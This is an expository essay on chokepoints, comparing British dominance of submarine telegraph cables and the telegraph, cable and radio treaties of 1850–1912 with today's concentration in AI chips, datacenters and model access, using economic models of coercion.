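# Compute chokepoints and the politics of telegraph cables: how dependent countries responded to foreign control

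## What chokepoints are, in telegraph cables and in AI computing

A chokepoint is a part of a network or supply chain that many depend on, few control and none can quickly replace. Submarine telegraph cables were chokepoints from the 1860s to the 1920s because most long-distance messages ran over lines that Britain owned, hosted or could cut. Artificial intelligence (AI) also has chokepoints, because the most capable models run on specialized chips in large datacenters, and a few firms and countries control the chips, the datacenters and the models.

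The controlling state is the one whose law or force reaches the chokepoint. A dependent state needs what passes through it but lacks that control. Denial means cutting a user off from the network, product or service. Interception means reading the traffic that passes through. Dependent states have responded with resentment, shared rules and workarounds, which are rival supplies, routes or technologies that reduce dependence.

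### A telegram in 1903

*Digital Chokepoints* (Porcellacchia, Trebesch and Wache, 2026), an economic study of every known international submarine cable since 1850, describes how early telegraph cables worked. They carried electrical pulses in Morse code, at first one message at a time, and operators decoded them by hand. In the 1890s a typical transatlantic cable could carry about 40 words a minute.

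Suppose a merchant in San Francisco cabled a buyer in Sydney in 1903. The merchant wrote the message on a form and gave it to a clerk, who could read it, and the telegraph company could refuse to send it. An operator then keyed it onto a landline to the Pacific coast of Canada, where a cable station sent it out over a submarine cable. The station needed landing rights, a government's permission to bring a cable ashore and operate it. That government could attach conditions, post a censor in the station or close the station.

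Telegraph signals faded with distance, so ocean routes ran from island to island. One stop was Fiji, which the Science Museum Group's *The legacy of undersea cables* describes as part of Britain's "all red line", a cable system that linked the empire without touching foreign soil. Fiji's first cable dates from 1902. At a relay station, the incoming current drew a wavy ink line on a paper tape, and an operator read the tape and keyed the message again onto the next cable. The full text was therefore readable at every stop, where a censor could copy, delay or drop it. Between stops, a ship could lift the cable with a grappling hook and cut it, but reading messages was much harder at sea than on land.

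Many merchants used commercial codes, mainly to save on words. A code hid a message's meaning from a casual reader but not its sender, address or time, and a censor could refuse anything that was not in plain language. The American merchant's message was within reach of British imperial authority for the whole ocean crossing.

### An AI request today

When a user in Nairobi asks a question of an AI model in an American datacenter, the developer's software first checks the user's account. At this point the developer can refuse the user, or everyone in the user's country, by withdrawing model access, which is permission to use a model that runs on its developer's or a cloud company's computers.

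The request then travels through a local internet provider, a landing station and one or more submarine cables. The local government can block it and a cable's owner can refuse to carry it. Porcellacchia and colleagues estimate that roughly 70 percent of global data flows cross at least one American-owned cable, up from less than 20 percent in the early 1990s. Encryption makes interception at this stage harder than it was in 1903. Someone who taps the cable can usually see which computers are exchanging data, and when, but not read the data itself.

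The system must normally decrypt the request in the datacenter before the model can process it. The developer can keep a record of the request, and a court or agency with authority over the developer can demand that record. The cloud company that owns the building can also end the developer's lease. Renting chips in another country over a network is called remote access, and the renter can lose it at short notice.

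The last chokepoint is the supply of chips. No official approves each request a chip handles, but a government may have decided years earlier whether that chip could go to that country. It does this through an export control, a law that requires a license before a good, technology or service reaches certain foreign users. A chip already in place generally keeps working without further permission, so a ban on new chips slows later development but leaves existing chips running. Loss of model access, by contrast, stops a user within seconds. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) treats access to the leading models as a privilege that the producing state can withdraw in days, and cites the American order of June 2026 that led one developer to disable two models worldwide.

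Users can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run them without the developer's continuing permission. They avoid the account check and, if they use a private machine, the foreign datacenter too, but they still need chips.

### The supply chain behind the chips

The economist Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, used the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index to measure how concentrated supply was at each step of AI production as of July 2026. The index is the sum of the squares of suppliers' market shares, multiplied by 10,000. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split equally among four firms scores 2,500. American competition authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

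| Step | What happens there | Leader and share | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Machines print the finest circuit patterns with extreme-ultraviolet light | ASML (Netherlands), 100% | about 10,000 |
| Fabrication | Factories make the most advanced processors | Taiwan, 92% | no figure |
| Memory | Firms make the fast memory that sits beside the processor | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, 100% together; the largest about 57% | 4,174 |
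| Packaging | A factory joins processor and memory into one working unit | TSMC (Taiwan), 90% | 8,100 |
| Chip design | Firms design and sell AI processors | Nvidia (United States), about 86% | no figure |
| Datacenters | Cloud companies rent out computing | Three American companies, 63% together | 1,410 |
| Models | Developers train and serve AI models | Largest provider, 19% of use on one platform | about 1,150 |

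Some of these numbers are less certain than others. The Taiwanese share comes from a 2021 study and may be out of date. The figure for models comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many developers' models. As Akimitsu notes, this figure is not a full count of use, and it leaves out people who use a developer's own app.

Competition among firms is strongest at the bottom of the table, where public debate is focused, and weakest higher up. It is also weak in raw materials, which come before any of these steps. China produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, a metal that some chips need. But a dependent state has to look at countries as well as firms. No developer dominates model production, yet Chinese organizations released 79 of the 164 leading models in Akimitsu's 2025 sample and American ones 68. A customer who dislikes one American developer can move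 to another, but a single order from Washington could apply to both. Computing power is also concentrated by country. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the United States and China account for about 90 percent of the capacity that develops and runs frontier systems.

No single state controls every step in making AI chips. A government that wanted to cut a rival off from the whole supply chain would need the cooperation of the Netherlands for lithography, Taiwan for fabrication and packaging, and South Korea for much of the memory.

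### Why networks form hubs, and when a state can use them

The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, supplied the theory that most writers on chokepoints now use. They describe a network as nodes (banks, exchanges, cable stations) and the ties between them. In many global networks a few nodes, the hubs, have far more ties than the rest. Hubs can form without anyone planning them, because newcomers tend to connect where others already have, since a network is worth more to each user as more people join. Large operators also have lower costs per message. Central firms see more of the business and learn faster, which draws in more partners. A challenger with a better product must still persuade many users to leave together.

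Their main example is SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks. In the 1970s an American bank, later Citibank, developed its own messaging system. European banks and its American competitors worried about depending on that system, so a group of them built SWIFT as an alternative. In 1977 about 500 firms in 22 countries used SWIFT. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and had become a chokepoint itself.

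According to Farrell and Newman, a state gains power from a hub only if it has both physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that can compel the hub's operators to hand over data or refuse service. Where hubs lie in several countries, those countries have to act together.

Farrell and Newman call interception the panopticon effect and denial the chokepoint effect. The two can require different legal powers. In finance, they found that the United States and its European allies could do both, as long as the allies agreed with each other. On the internet, the United States could make companies provide information even without its allies' consent, but it had no domestic institution for cutting other states out of the network. Export law now gives the United States something close to the power to cut other states off from AI models, as the June 2026 order showed.

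The two uses also conflict. Interception works best while foreigners keep sending their traffic through the hub and suspect nothing, but denial is visible at once and gives everyone else a reason to look for another route.

Farrell and Newman argue against an older view, which they associate with Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, that interdependence makes countries vulnerable to one another and that lopsided networks even out as others fill the gaps. They argue that hubs reinforce themselves and resist change in the short to medium term, but concede that networks may change in the longer term. The two views therefore differ partly over how long such change takes. The telegraph is better evidence on this question than the internet because its hubs have already formed and disappeared. Farrell and Newman cite the telegraph as a precedent, noting that Britain planned before 1914 to use its near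 monopoly on communications against enemy economies and that Germany turned to wireless.

### Why market share does not measure power

A supplier's market share is only a partial guide to its power, because the harm from cutting off buyers also depends on how well they can manage with what remains. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When relative prices change, buyers switch suppliers readily if σ is 5 but with difficulty if it is 2.

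Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025), in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, derive the cost of losing a supplier from a standard production function. Suppose that a country buys some input from several sources and a controlling state cuts off sources that account for a share s of the spending. Each source enters the input's overall price as one term in a sum, and each term's size is proportional to that source's share of spending. The denial therefore leaves 1 − s of the sum. The overall price is the sum raised to the power 1/(1 − σ), so the cost of the input rises by a factor of

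(1 − s)^(−1/(σ − 1))

| Share of spending cut off | Cost multiplied by, if σ = 2 | Cost multiplied by, if σ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.19 |
| 85% | 6.7 | 1.61 |
| 90% | 10 | 1.78 |
| 95% | 20 | 2.11 |
| 99% | 100 | 3.16 |

A supplier with 90 percent of a market where buyers can switch easily (1.78) has less power than one with 50 percent of a market where they cannot (2.0). The table also shows that power rises steeply as a supplier nears full control. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) stress the difference between controlling 95 percent of a market and controlling 85 percent in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, an article for the International Monetary Fund. They argue that a medium-sized economy can resist a good deal of the pressure if a rival supplier holds as little as a tenth of the market. Their example is Russia, which developed its own payment system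 after the Western sanctions of 2014 and connected to Chinese ones. They think this helps explain why the sweeping financial sanctions after 2022 had somewhat muted effects. It can only be part of the explanation, since Russia also kept selling oil and gas to China and India.

The formula assumes that σ is the same for every pair of suppliers and is above 1. At 1 or below, losing any one source stops production altogether and the formula gives no answer. The formula also assumes that the buying country is too small to affect world prices and that the remaining sellers can serve every new customer at the old price. A payment system may come close to meeting this last condition, since adding another bank costs it little, but a chip factory already running at full capacity does not. A rival chipmaker with 10 percent of the market therefore offers less protection than the table implies, at least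 until it can build more factories.

The formula also gives only the cost of the input. In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2024), the damage is smaller when the input accounts for less of total spending. If an input makes up a twentieth of a product's cost, a tenfold rise in its price adds only about 12 percent to that cost under their assumptions. This result assumes that firms can use less of the expensive input and more of something else. Akimitsu points to gallium, which makes up a negligible part of a chip's cost. Even a large rise in its price hardly matters, but if a chip needs gallium and none is for sale, nobody can make the chip. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) makes the general point that when inputs complement one another, a shortage spreads through the production network, and a country can lose far more than one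 would predict from its spending shares.

Heavy traffic can also make a route look more critical than it is. *Macroeconomic Risks from Maritime Trade Disruptions (2026)* finds that a busy shipping passage can close with little economic loss if the same goods arrive by other routes and from other sellers. The same is largely true of cables. Porcellacchia and colleagues calculate that losing any single cable today would cause almost no loss, while cutting just 15 in the English Channel or off the American East Coast would disrupt 20 to 25 percent of global data flows. They also simulated an American embargo on the use of American-owned cables and found the largest losses in Central and South America, where substitutes are scarcest. American opportunities for surveillance, by contrast, are worldwide. A state can tap the data that cross its cables, and although encryption usually hides the content,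 the state can still see which computers are in contact and when. Traffic share is therefore a fair measure of exposure to surveillance but a poor measure of the harm a state could do by denying access.

The extra cost of denial also changes over time, because σ usually rises. In the first week a buyer has only existing stocks and existing suppliers. Over several years it can redesign products, retrain staff and build factories. If the supplier has half the market, a rise in σ from 2 to 5 cuts the extra cost of denial from 100 percent to 19 percent. The share s may fall as well, as new suppliers enter. An embargo that is crippling at first can therefore become merely expensive, provided the dependent state survives the first years and uses them to develop a workaround.

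Governments can anticipate coercion and prepare for it. In the model of Clayton and colleagues, each dependent state subsidizes a home alternative and restricts use of the foreign system. Each departure makes the shared system less valuable to those who stay, which encourages more of them to leave, and all end up poorer than if no state had coerced or prepared for coercion. The controlling state can gain by credibly limiting what it will demand, because others then have less reason to leave. On this theory, shared rules that are credible may benefit powerful states as well as weak ones.

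### Earlier comparisons between cables and AI

Several writers have compared telegraph cables with AI. The fullest comparison is in an online essay by Reddy, who argues that Britain's cable network may be a close historical analogue for the concentration of AI. Reddy attributes Britain's leverage to high fixed costs, the attraction of a network that everyone else already used, and scarce complements such as landing rights, relay stations and repair capacity. Britain exercised control through routing, prices and censorship without needing a formal treaty, which made its coercion flexible and deniable. Wireless, rival routes and a loss of legitimacy eventually weakened Britain's control. Reddy warns that countries without leading AI could become "model-taker" economies whose access others can slow, make conditional or withdraw.

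Most of this carries over to AI, but the claim about network effects applies less well. A telegraph line is useless unless it reaches the other party, whereas an AI model works for one person whether or not anyone else uses it. Akimitsu's data is consistent with that difference, since it shows use spread across a dozen providers. High costs and scarce equipment explain the concentration in AI better than network effects do. Telegraphy also had no counterpart to open-weight models, which users can download, because a cable could not be copied.

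Other authors connect cables and AI in different ways. Widdicombe (2025), writing about two cable samples in the collection of Museums Victoria in Australia, sees both technologies as layers of extraction, labour and mythmaking. This comparison is more about materials and rhetoric than coercion. Frazier (2026), in *Deterring Cable Sabotage in the AI Era*, focuses on a physical connection. Undersea cables link AI datacenters to the rest of the world, so a weakness in the cables limits the datacenters.

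Determining how dependent states behave requires evidence from cases. For each case, from the British cables to the June 2026 order, the first question is whether the controlling state controlled the wire, the landing place, the machine, or the permission to use it. The next is whether it denied service, intercepted traffic, or only held the power to do either. The others are which states or firms responded, whether they protested, built a workaround or negotiated rules, and how many years passed between the first use of the chokepoint and a response that reduced the dependence.

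## How Britain came to dominate the world's cables, 1850–1914

The first working submarine cable crossed the English Channel in 1851. A cable across the Atlantic failed after about a month in 1858, and a lasting one followed in 1866. By the early 1870s cables also reached India, Australia, East Asia and South America. British firms built, laid and operated almost all of them. Hunt's *To Rule the Waves* attributes this to Britain having both the means, as the leading industrial economy, and the motive, as a maritime trading nation with an empire to run.

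### Insulation, factories, engineers and money

A submarine cable had a copper wire at its core, insulation around it to stop the current leaking into the sea, and an outer armour of iron wires. Manufacturers insulated the wire with gutta-percha, a tree resin from Malaya that softens in hot water, hardens as it cools and lasts well on a cold seabed. British rule over much of Southeast Asia gave British manufacturers a cheap and reliable supply, according to Tworek and John in *Global Communications*. By the early twentieth century the industry had stripped the region's rainforests of the resin.

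Until the 1890s, factories on the banks of the Thames made almost all the world's submarine cable, as Müller and Tworek explain in *'The telegraph and the bank'*. Many other countries had to import technicians and operators along with the cable.

In a long cable, unlike an overhead land line, a sharp pulse sent into one end came out late and smeared at the other because of electrical induction across the insulation. If the operator keyed too fast, the dots and dashes ran together. The delay and smearing grew with the square of the cable's length. The Channel cable was about 25 miles long and an Atlantic cable about 2,000, or 80 times as long, so in a cable of the same design the delay would be some 6,400 times as great.

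After the failure of 1858 the British government paid for an inquiry, and in 1861 physicists and engineers formed a committee that devised standard units of resistance, current and voltage. Precise measurement soon helped cable companies with repairs, because engineers who knew the resistance of a mile of wire could measure the resistance between the shore and a fault and work out where a repair ship should start grappling. Hunt argues that German, French and American scientists did not develop this field in the same way because their countries had no submarine cables to run. British engineers learned from each cable how to build and mend the next. Bruton notes in *British cable telegraphy in World War One* that British companies and the British state also held most of the equipment for cutting and repairing cables.

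The money for submarine cables came partly from the sale of Britain's inland telegraph lines. Parliament approved their purchase by the state in 1868, which left their former investors with cash and an interest in telegraphy, and many of them turned to submarine cables. *The Far Eastern Telegraphs* (Ahvenainen, 1981) describes one company, founded in London in 1869 to reach China, that issued £525,000 in £10 shares. The section from Singapore to Hong Kong alone cost £508,000, and the manufacturer took £100,000 of that in the new company's shares. By 1873 the company had about 1,400 shareholders, most of them private individuals.

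### Landing places

Rivals could buy or learn most of this. British factories sold cable to foreigners, and American investors had enough capital to compete on the Atlantic by the 1880s. By the end of the 1890s a German manufacturer, Felten and Guilleaume, owned a transatlantic cable company.

Landing places were much harder to obtain. An ocean route needed relay stations, and Britain had colonies and islands along most of the useful routes, while France and Germany did not. To reach their own colonies in East Asia, they had to connect their cables to foreign-owned lines that crossed foreign territory, and Ahvenainen concludes that this made an independent cable policy impossible for them. Once the United States held Hawaii, Guam and the Philippines after 1898, it could lay a cable across the Pacific without asking another government for permission to land it. Naval power also mattered, because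 a rival's cable was useful in wartime only if British ships could not cut it.

Landing rights also protected the companies that got them first, because a competitor could not bring a cable ashore without them, even if its cable was better and its prices were lower. Cables were expensive and risky, so governments usually granted these rights as a monopoly for 20 or 30 years. In 1854 Newfoundland, where the Atlantic is narrow, gave one company a monopoly for 50 years.

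### The Eastern companies and their partners

The largest beneficiary was the Eastern and Associated Telegraph Companies, a group that John Pender, a British textile merchant, assembled from about 1870. By 1898 it owned more than 50,000 miles of cable, roughly a third of the world's total, and carried about two million messages a year. It completely controlled the route from Britain to India and Australasia and had a near monopoly between Britain and South America.

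Winseck and Pike (2008), in *Communication and empire*, find that Pender's companies used much the same methods across South America. They sought an exclusive concession, agreed with possible competitors to divide the market, and cultivated the local elite. By 1873 the companies held exclusive rights across the continent for terms of 25 to 60 years.

On the route to India, the group overcame an existing rival, a land line through the Ottoman Empire and Persia that had opened in 1865. Messages sent over it took five days or more to reach London and often arrived garbled. Eastern's cable opened in 1870, and in 1878 most of the operators of the land routes joined Eastern in a cartel. The Ottoman telegraph administration stayed out. The cartel gave its members a reason to send traffic over one another's lines, and within about 15 years their share of the business rose from 80 percent to almost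 99 percent, leaving very little for the Ottoman lines.

A partner, the Danish Great Northern Telegraph Company, controlled the route across Russia. Founded in 1869, it used the Russian state's Siberian land line and its own cables to reach China and Japan. In 1870 it agreed with Pender to divide the East Asian market. Li Hung-chang, the official developing China's own telegraphs, granted Great Northern exclusive rights in China in 1881. Eastern demanded a share, laid new cables and won the support of the British Foreign Office, and Great Northern gave way in agreements of 1883 and 1886. The two companies later ran a joint purse, pooling their revenue and dividing it in agreed proportions, so neither gained much by undercutting the other.

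Headrick, in *Radio Versus Cable*, writes that Eastern controlled Great Northern, the Danish company. Ahvenainen, who used the archives of Eastern and of the British and Danish governments, describes something closer to a junior partnership in which Great Northern also depended on Russia. The difference matters politically because, although Eastern could influence prices on the Siberian route, the wires were subject to Russian law, and Russia, not Eastern, could read or stop the telegrams.

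These arrangements affected Japan. During its war with China in 1894, it tried to buy the cable to Korea from Great Northern, but the company refused. Two years later W. H. Stone, a foreign engineer in the Japanese telegraph service, explained why Japan disliked the companies' plan for a Pacific cable. He said that European countries could fall back on land lines, but Japan, as an island state, would face a virtual monopoly if one group held all its cables.

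The group's hold over the American Pacific cable was secret. Congress had argued for years over whether the government should own such a line when a new firm, the Commercial Pacific Cable Company, offered in 1901 to build it without a subsidy. Some members of Congress suspected a link with Eastern, so the American concession of 1902 required a route to China independent of all foreign companies and barred the firm from most price agreements. The cable reached Manila in 1903.

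By then the firm had negotiated with Eastern, which held landing rights in the Philippines and, with Great Northern, exclusive rights in China. In return for access, two Eastern companies took half the capital and Great Northern took a quarter, leaving the American founders with the last quarter. The foreign owners put their shares in directors' names, and Eastern recorded its investment under a vague heading in its accounts. Müller and Tworek report that the partners kept a single copy of the contract, in a London box with six locks. The American government learned of the arrangement only in 1921.

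### What the ownership figures leave out

In 1908, according to Headrick, British firms owned 56.2 percent of the world's submarine cable network, American firms 19.5 percent and French firms 9.4 percent. Ahvenainen puts the British or British-owned share at about 80 percent up to the First World War. Differences in date and in the treatment of subsidiaries may explain part of the gap.

Even the lower figure overstates Britain's commercial position, because a mile of cable in the South Pacific counts as much as a mile on the world's busiest route. In 1900 thirteen North Atlantic cables carried up to 10,000 messages a day. At that rate they would have carried about 3.6 million a year, nearly twice as many as the whole Eastern group carried in 1898. The most heavily used Atlantic cables belonged to two American firms, Western Union and Commercial Cable, and in 1911 Western Union leased the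 last two that British firms owned.

Western Union owned a telegraph network across the United States, and the British-led Anglo-American Telegraph Company needed that network to collect and deliver messages. Because Western Union controlled this access to customers, it could set its own terms for joining the existing cartel when it entered the Atlantic cable business in 1882, and British ownership of the cables did little to prevent this.

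The same figures understate Britain's political position. The fastest and busiest Atlantic cables all touched British or Canadian soil, including the American-owned ones, so the British government could monitor traffic to and from the United States. Many other foreign cables also passed through Britain or its colonies. Farrell and Newman's point that power over a hub depends on jurisdiction applies here, because a landing station was subject to local law whoever owned the cable.

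Winseck and Pike object to counting cables by the country where their owners were registered. Some of the examples below come from their work.

| Cables | Usual label | Who owned or influenced them | Where they landed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Union and Commercial Cable, North Atlantic | American | American firms | Busiest lines touched British or Canadian soil |
| Commercial Pacific | American | Eastern 50%, Great Northern 25%, American founders 25% | American territory and China |
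| Halifax and Bermudas; Direct West India | British | Commercial Cable, an American firm | British colonies |
| South American Cable Company, from 1902 | French | French state, in a cartel with Eastern's South American company | West Africa and Brazil |

### The All Red Line and the fear of isolation

British officials felt vulnerable despite Britain's dominance. They had come to run colonies and fleets by telegraph, so they had more to lose than anyone if the cables failed. Several important lines crossed foreign territory. The first cable to Australia ran through Dutch Java, and the land lines to India ran through Turkey, Persia or Russia. When cables to Australasia failed during a period of tension with Russia, the Australian colonies mobilized troops and manned their coastal batteries.

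The proposed remedy was the all-British "All Red" system, named after the colour of the empire on maps. It still lacked a cable across the Pacific, which Sandford Fleming, a Canadian railway engineer, had promoted since the 1870s to link Canada with Australia and New Zealand. His supporters wanted both a safer route and more trade. Telegrams from Canada to Australia had to go through Europe, and supporters blamed the private companies for keeping the very high prices in place. Some also feared that German, French or American investors might buy control of the Eastern group.

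Eastern fought the plan, which threatened its monopoly of Australasian traffic. In principle, British policy supported the company's position, since the state was not supposed to compete with private cable companies. A government committee that reported in 1902 still opposed any general purchase of cables by the state. However, it wanted each important colony and naval base to have one cable to Britain that landed only on British or friendly neutral soil, with alternative routes where war made them essential.

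The governments made an exception for the Pacific. Britain, Canada, New Zealand and three Australian colonies shared the cost of about £2 million for a cable that opened in 1902. It ran from British Columbia to Fanning Island, a remote atoll that Britain had annexed in 1888, and on through Fiji and Norfolk Island. Müller and Tworek judge both this cable and the American one to be economic failures, since traffic never came close to covering the initial cost. That is a fair verdict on the hope of creating new markets, but profit is a less useful test of a line that governments wanted as insurance.

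The Committee of Imperial Defence's *Report of the Standing Sub-Committee* (1911) assessed how secure Britain's submarine cable communications would be in wartime. According to Bruton, who draws on the historian Paul Kennedy's 1971 article "Imperial Cable Communications and Strategy", an enemy would have had to cut 49 cables to isolate Britain, 15 to isolate Canada and 5 to isolate South Africa. The committee considered the isolation of Britain practically impossible. South Africa was less safe, and even in Britain the loss of a few busy cables could have caused long delays.

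### Profit and state design

Historians disagree about how far the British state designed this network. Kennedy and Headrick stress strategy and rivalry between the great powers. Winseck and Pike think such accounts project the conflicts of the First World War onto an earlier period, when companies from several countries mostly cooperated in cartels. Müller and Tworek argue that until the 1890s companies followed the empire only as far as it was profitable, and that governments then increasingly wanted cables for military and imperial reasons.

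The location of the early cables supports the commercial explanation. Investors connected the rich North Atlantic first. Cables did not encircle Africa until the 1880s, and many colonies remained among the worst-connected places in the world. Müller and Tworek note that James Anderson, Eastern's managing director, saw no point in a cable to places that lacked even a sandbank for fishing. In 1910, after two decades of rising state involvement, the world's governments together still owned less than 20 percent of its cables.

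But state ownership is too narrow a measure of how much governments shaped the network. The government of India paid for the Persian Gulf cables of the 1860s, long before the supposed turning point. Between 1880 and 1902, Britain paid private British cable companies about $13.9 million in subsidies, more than half of it for Africa, where traffic alone would not have justified the lines. France, Germany and Portugal paid another $2.5 million to Eastern's African companies. These governments were helping pay for their own dependence on a British firm, presumably because it was cheaper than building a separate network.

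The state and the companies also sometimes worked against each other. In 1896 Eastern asked the Foreign Office to support its partner's application to land a Pacific cable in Japan. The Post Office and the Colonial Office were unenthusiastic because the scheme would compete with the planned All Red route, and Britain instead asked Japan to delay its decision. Eastern later concealed its Pacific dealings with the Americans from the British government.

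On this evidence, companies built most of the network for profit, and Britain designed a smaller part for control, mainly in India, in Africa and across the Pacific. But commercial cables ran through London and British colonies because the customers, investors and convenient islands were there. The government could therefore use its authority over those places whatever a line's original purpose, and first did so worldwide in the Boer War of 1899–1902.

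## Treaties on telegraphs, cables and radio, 1865–1912

By the time of the Boer War, governments had been making common rules for telegraphy for more than thirty years. They signed a general telegraph convention in 1865, a convention protecting submarine cables in 1884, and radio conventions in 1906 and 1912. The treaties covered how networks would connect, how to set prices and who would pay for damage. None of them stopped a government from cutting off messages when it thought its security was at stake.

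### The International Telegraph Union

In the 1860s a telegram from Paris to Constantinople crossed the lines of several states, and each could set its own price, office hours and order of priority. Small groups of countries made the first agreements. On 17 May 1865 twenty European delegations signed a general convention in Paris and founded the International Telegraph Union, according to *From Semaphore to Satellite* (1965), the centenary history by its successor, the International Telecommunication Union. Members revised the convention in Vienna and Rome, and in July 1875 they signed a new one at St Petersburg that remained the basis of the union until the 1930s.

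The full text of the St Petersburg telegraph convention is in *Convention télégraphique internationale de Saint-Pétersbourg et Règlement et tarifs y annexés*, published in Berne in 1876 by the telegraph union's office, the Bureau international des administrations télégraphiques. Fifteen states signed the convention. They agreed to charge the same rate for all telegrams sent between two member countries by the same route, wherever in those countries a message began or ended, although a state in Europe could divide itself into two zones. The rate combined a terminal charge for the country at each end with a transit charge for every country in between, and governments settled the accounts in francs. A transit country therefore earned money from messages in which it had no other interest, which gave it a reason to keep transmitting them.

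The regulations were very detailed. Direct wires between the busiest cities had to be at least five millimetres thick. Ordinary full-day offices were open from eight in the morning until at least nine in the evening. When offices in two countries shared a direct wire, the one whose national capital was further west gave the signal to close. The Spectator reported in August 1875 that British delegates objected to unlimited Sunday business, and the conference let each country shorten its Sunday hours if it notified the others.

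Article 1 recognized everyone's right to correspond by international telegraph, and Article 2 committed governments to protect the secrecy of messages. Under Article 3 they accepted no liability for the service. Two further articles let them interrupt it:

- Article 7 let a government stop any private telegram that seemed dangerous to the security of the state or contrary to its laws, public order or morals.
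- Article 8 let a government suspend international service indefinitely, either altogether or only on certain lines and for certain kinds of message, as long as it immediately told the other member governments.

Officials had to read a telegram to apply Article 7 to its contents, so the article depended on interception. Article 8 let a government suspend service without giving a reason, advance warning, a time limit or compensation. A government could refuse coded private telegrams to or from its own territory, but Article 6 required it to carry those passing through to other countries unless it had suspended service under Article 8. A state with many routes across its territory could therefore use Article 8 against messages between other countries, as Britain did in 1899.

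Governments already had these powers over telegraph offices on their own soil, and Articles 7 and 8 made clear that they kept them when they recognized a right to correspond. The United States never signed the treaty but still censored cables in 1898.

### Companies and countries outside the union

The union was an agreement among states. The private companies that owned most undersea cables could submit proposals to the 1875 conference, but only state telegraph administrations could vote. Article 19 left relations with private companies and non-member states to the regulations.

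Governments could still bind a company through its landing rights. One French concession forbade a cable company to interrupt its service unless the line failed or the French government ordered a suspension under Article 8 of the treaty. The company had not signed the treaty, but it had to obey that article to keep its landing rights.

Britain sent delegates to St Petersburg but did not sign the convention. It later joined, and in 1903 it hosted the telegraph union's conference in London. The United States stayed out, largely because private companies ran its telegraphs. In 1912 its delegates gave the same reason for taking no part in decisions on radio charges, according to the British government's edition of that year's radio treaty, *International Radiotelegraph Convention* (HMSO, 1913).

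Equal votes in the union therefore gave members little control over the mostly British ocean cables. Common tariffs did not make telegrams cheap either. The 1875 tables included a uniform rate between Europe and India, but a uniform rate could still be high. Tworek and John note that the British member of Parliament John Henniker Heaton was still complaining in 1912 that 99 percent of the population could not afford to send a cable.

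### Protecting cables in peacetime

Anchors and fishing gear could break cables on the open seabed, often outside any country's territorial waters, where it was unclear who could punish the culprit. Twenty-six states, including Britain and the United States, signed a convention on cable damage in Paris in March 1884, and it came into force in 1888. It was easier for the United States to join this convention than the telegraph union, because the convention required new criminal penalties but no control over company prices.

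The National Security Archive's *Protection of Submarine Cables* reproduces the text. Article 2 made it an offence to break or damage a cable deliberately or through culpable negligence, unless the crew acted to save their lives or their ship after taking proper precautions. Other ships had to stay at least a nautical mile from a ship repairing a cable, and a quarter of a mile from buoys marking a damaged one. Fishing boats had up to 24 hours to move.

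Fishing nets often caught on cables, and a fisherman who tried to pull his net free could break the cable. Article 7 of this convention required the cable's owner to pay for the net if the fisherman cut it loose instead, which spared the company a much more expensive repair. To claim, the captain had to make a declaration within 24 hours of reaching port, supported where possible by a statement from the crew. A company that damaged another's cable while laying or mending its own had to pay for that repair.

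Under the treaty, a warship could demand papers proving an offending foreign ship's nationality and write a report, but the courts of that ship's own country tried the case. Each government therefore had to pass its own law, as Britain did with the *Submarine Telegraph Act, 1885* (Irish Statute Book). Canada, Newfoundland, New Zealand and the self-governing colonies in Australia and southern Africa were outside the treaty at first, and the last of them joined in September 1888.

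The convention did not regulate landing rights, prices or the reading of messages. Article 15 also left belligerents' "liberty of action" untouched, so a navy at war could cut a cable, even one owned by a neutral country, without breaking the treaty. Any wartime protection had to come from the general law of war, which had no settled rule on cutting cables.

### Marconi's refusal to connect

Radio, then called wireless telegraphy, first became a business at sea, since no cable could reach a moving ship. Coast stations received ships' messages and forwarded them by ordinary telegraph. The leading supplier was a London company that the Italian inventor Guglielmo Marconi founded in 1897. Its stations refused to exchange messages with ships that used rival equipment. Shipowners wanted equipment that could reach as many coast stations as possible, so every new Marconi station made competitors'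 equipment less useful.

Gabriele Balbi's *How Marconi Influenced Italian Telegraphic Policy* describes how Marconi stations on both sides of the Atlantic refused to communicate with the ship carrying the German emperor's brother home from the United States in 1902, because it had German apparatus. Germany, France and the United States regarded this policy of refusal as a British attempt to extend dominance in cables to radio.

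Marconi defended his exclusive terms in a letter to the Italian government in January 1904. He wrote that different systems could not communicate, that his rivals had copied his patents, that he had promised other customers the same terms, and that none of them had asked for a change. The technical argument was weak, since American delegates reported in 1906 that their navy had been using eight systems successfully. His complaint about patents was more serious, because an obligation to connect would make his company's stations serve the customers of firms he accused of copying him.

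Germany called a conference in Berlin in August 1903, with nine delegations. *Preliminary Conference at Berlin on Wireless Telegraphy* (Neilson, 1903) contains the minutes, translated by an employee of the Eastern cable company. The German delegates complained that Lloyd's, the London shipping and insurance institution, had agreed to use only Marconi equipment and had stopped its stations from answering other ships. They proposed that coast stations should accept messages sent with any system. They also wanted to exclude companies that refused such messages in countries outside the treaty.

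Britain's delegate, J. C. Lamb, replied that his government had no legal power over wireless messages to ships outside territorial waters. The government would need a new law, and Parliament might be unwilling to harm firms that had built a service under existing law. The French delegate answered that laws could change, and that waiting would only increase the number of interests that regulation might hurt. Britain also suggested compensation, for example through a higher charge for messages from ships with other equipment.

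Italy went further in Marconi's defence. Luigi Solari, one of its delegates, wanted governments to adopt the best single system, which would then have meant Marconi's. Balbi reports that Marconi's company had been paying Solari since 1903. Italy had also agreed by contract to use only Marconi's equipment for commercial radio for 14 years from February 1903, in exchange for free use of his patents.

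Seven delegations endorsed a duty to connect ships with shore stations. *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (Howeth, 1963) reprints their protocol and the reservations of Britain and Italy.

### The bargain of 1906 and its revision

Twenty-seven countries signed a binding convention in Berlin in November 1906. Britain was now willing to accept a duty to connect, but the Postmaster-General told Parliament that its delegates had instructions not to sign without adequate protection for British naval and commercial interests (Hansard, 1906).

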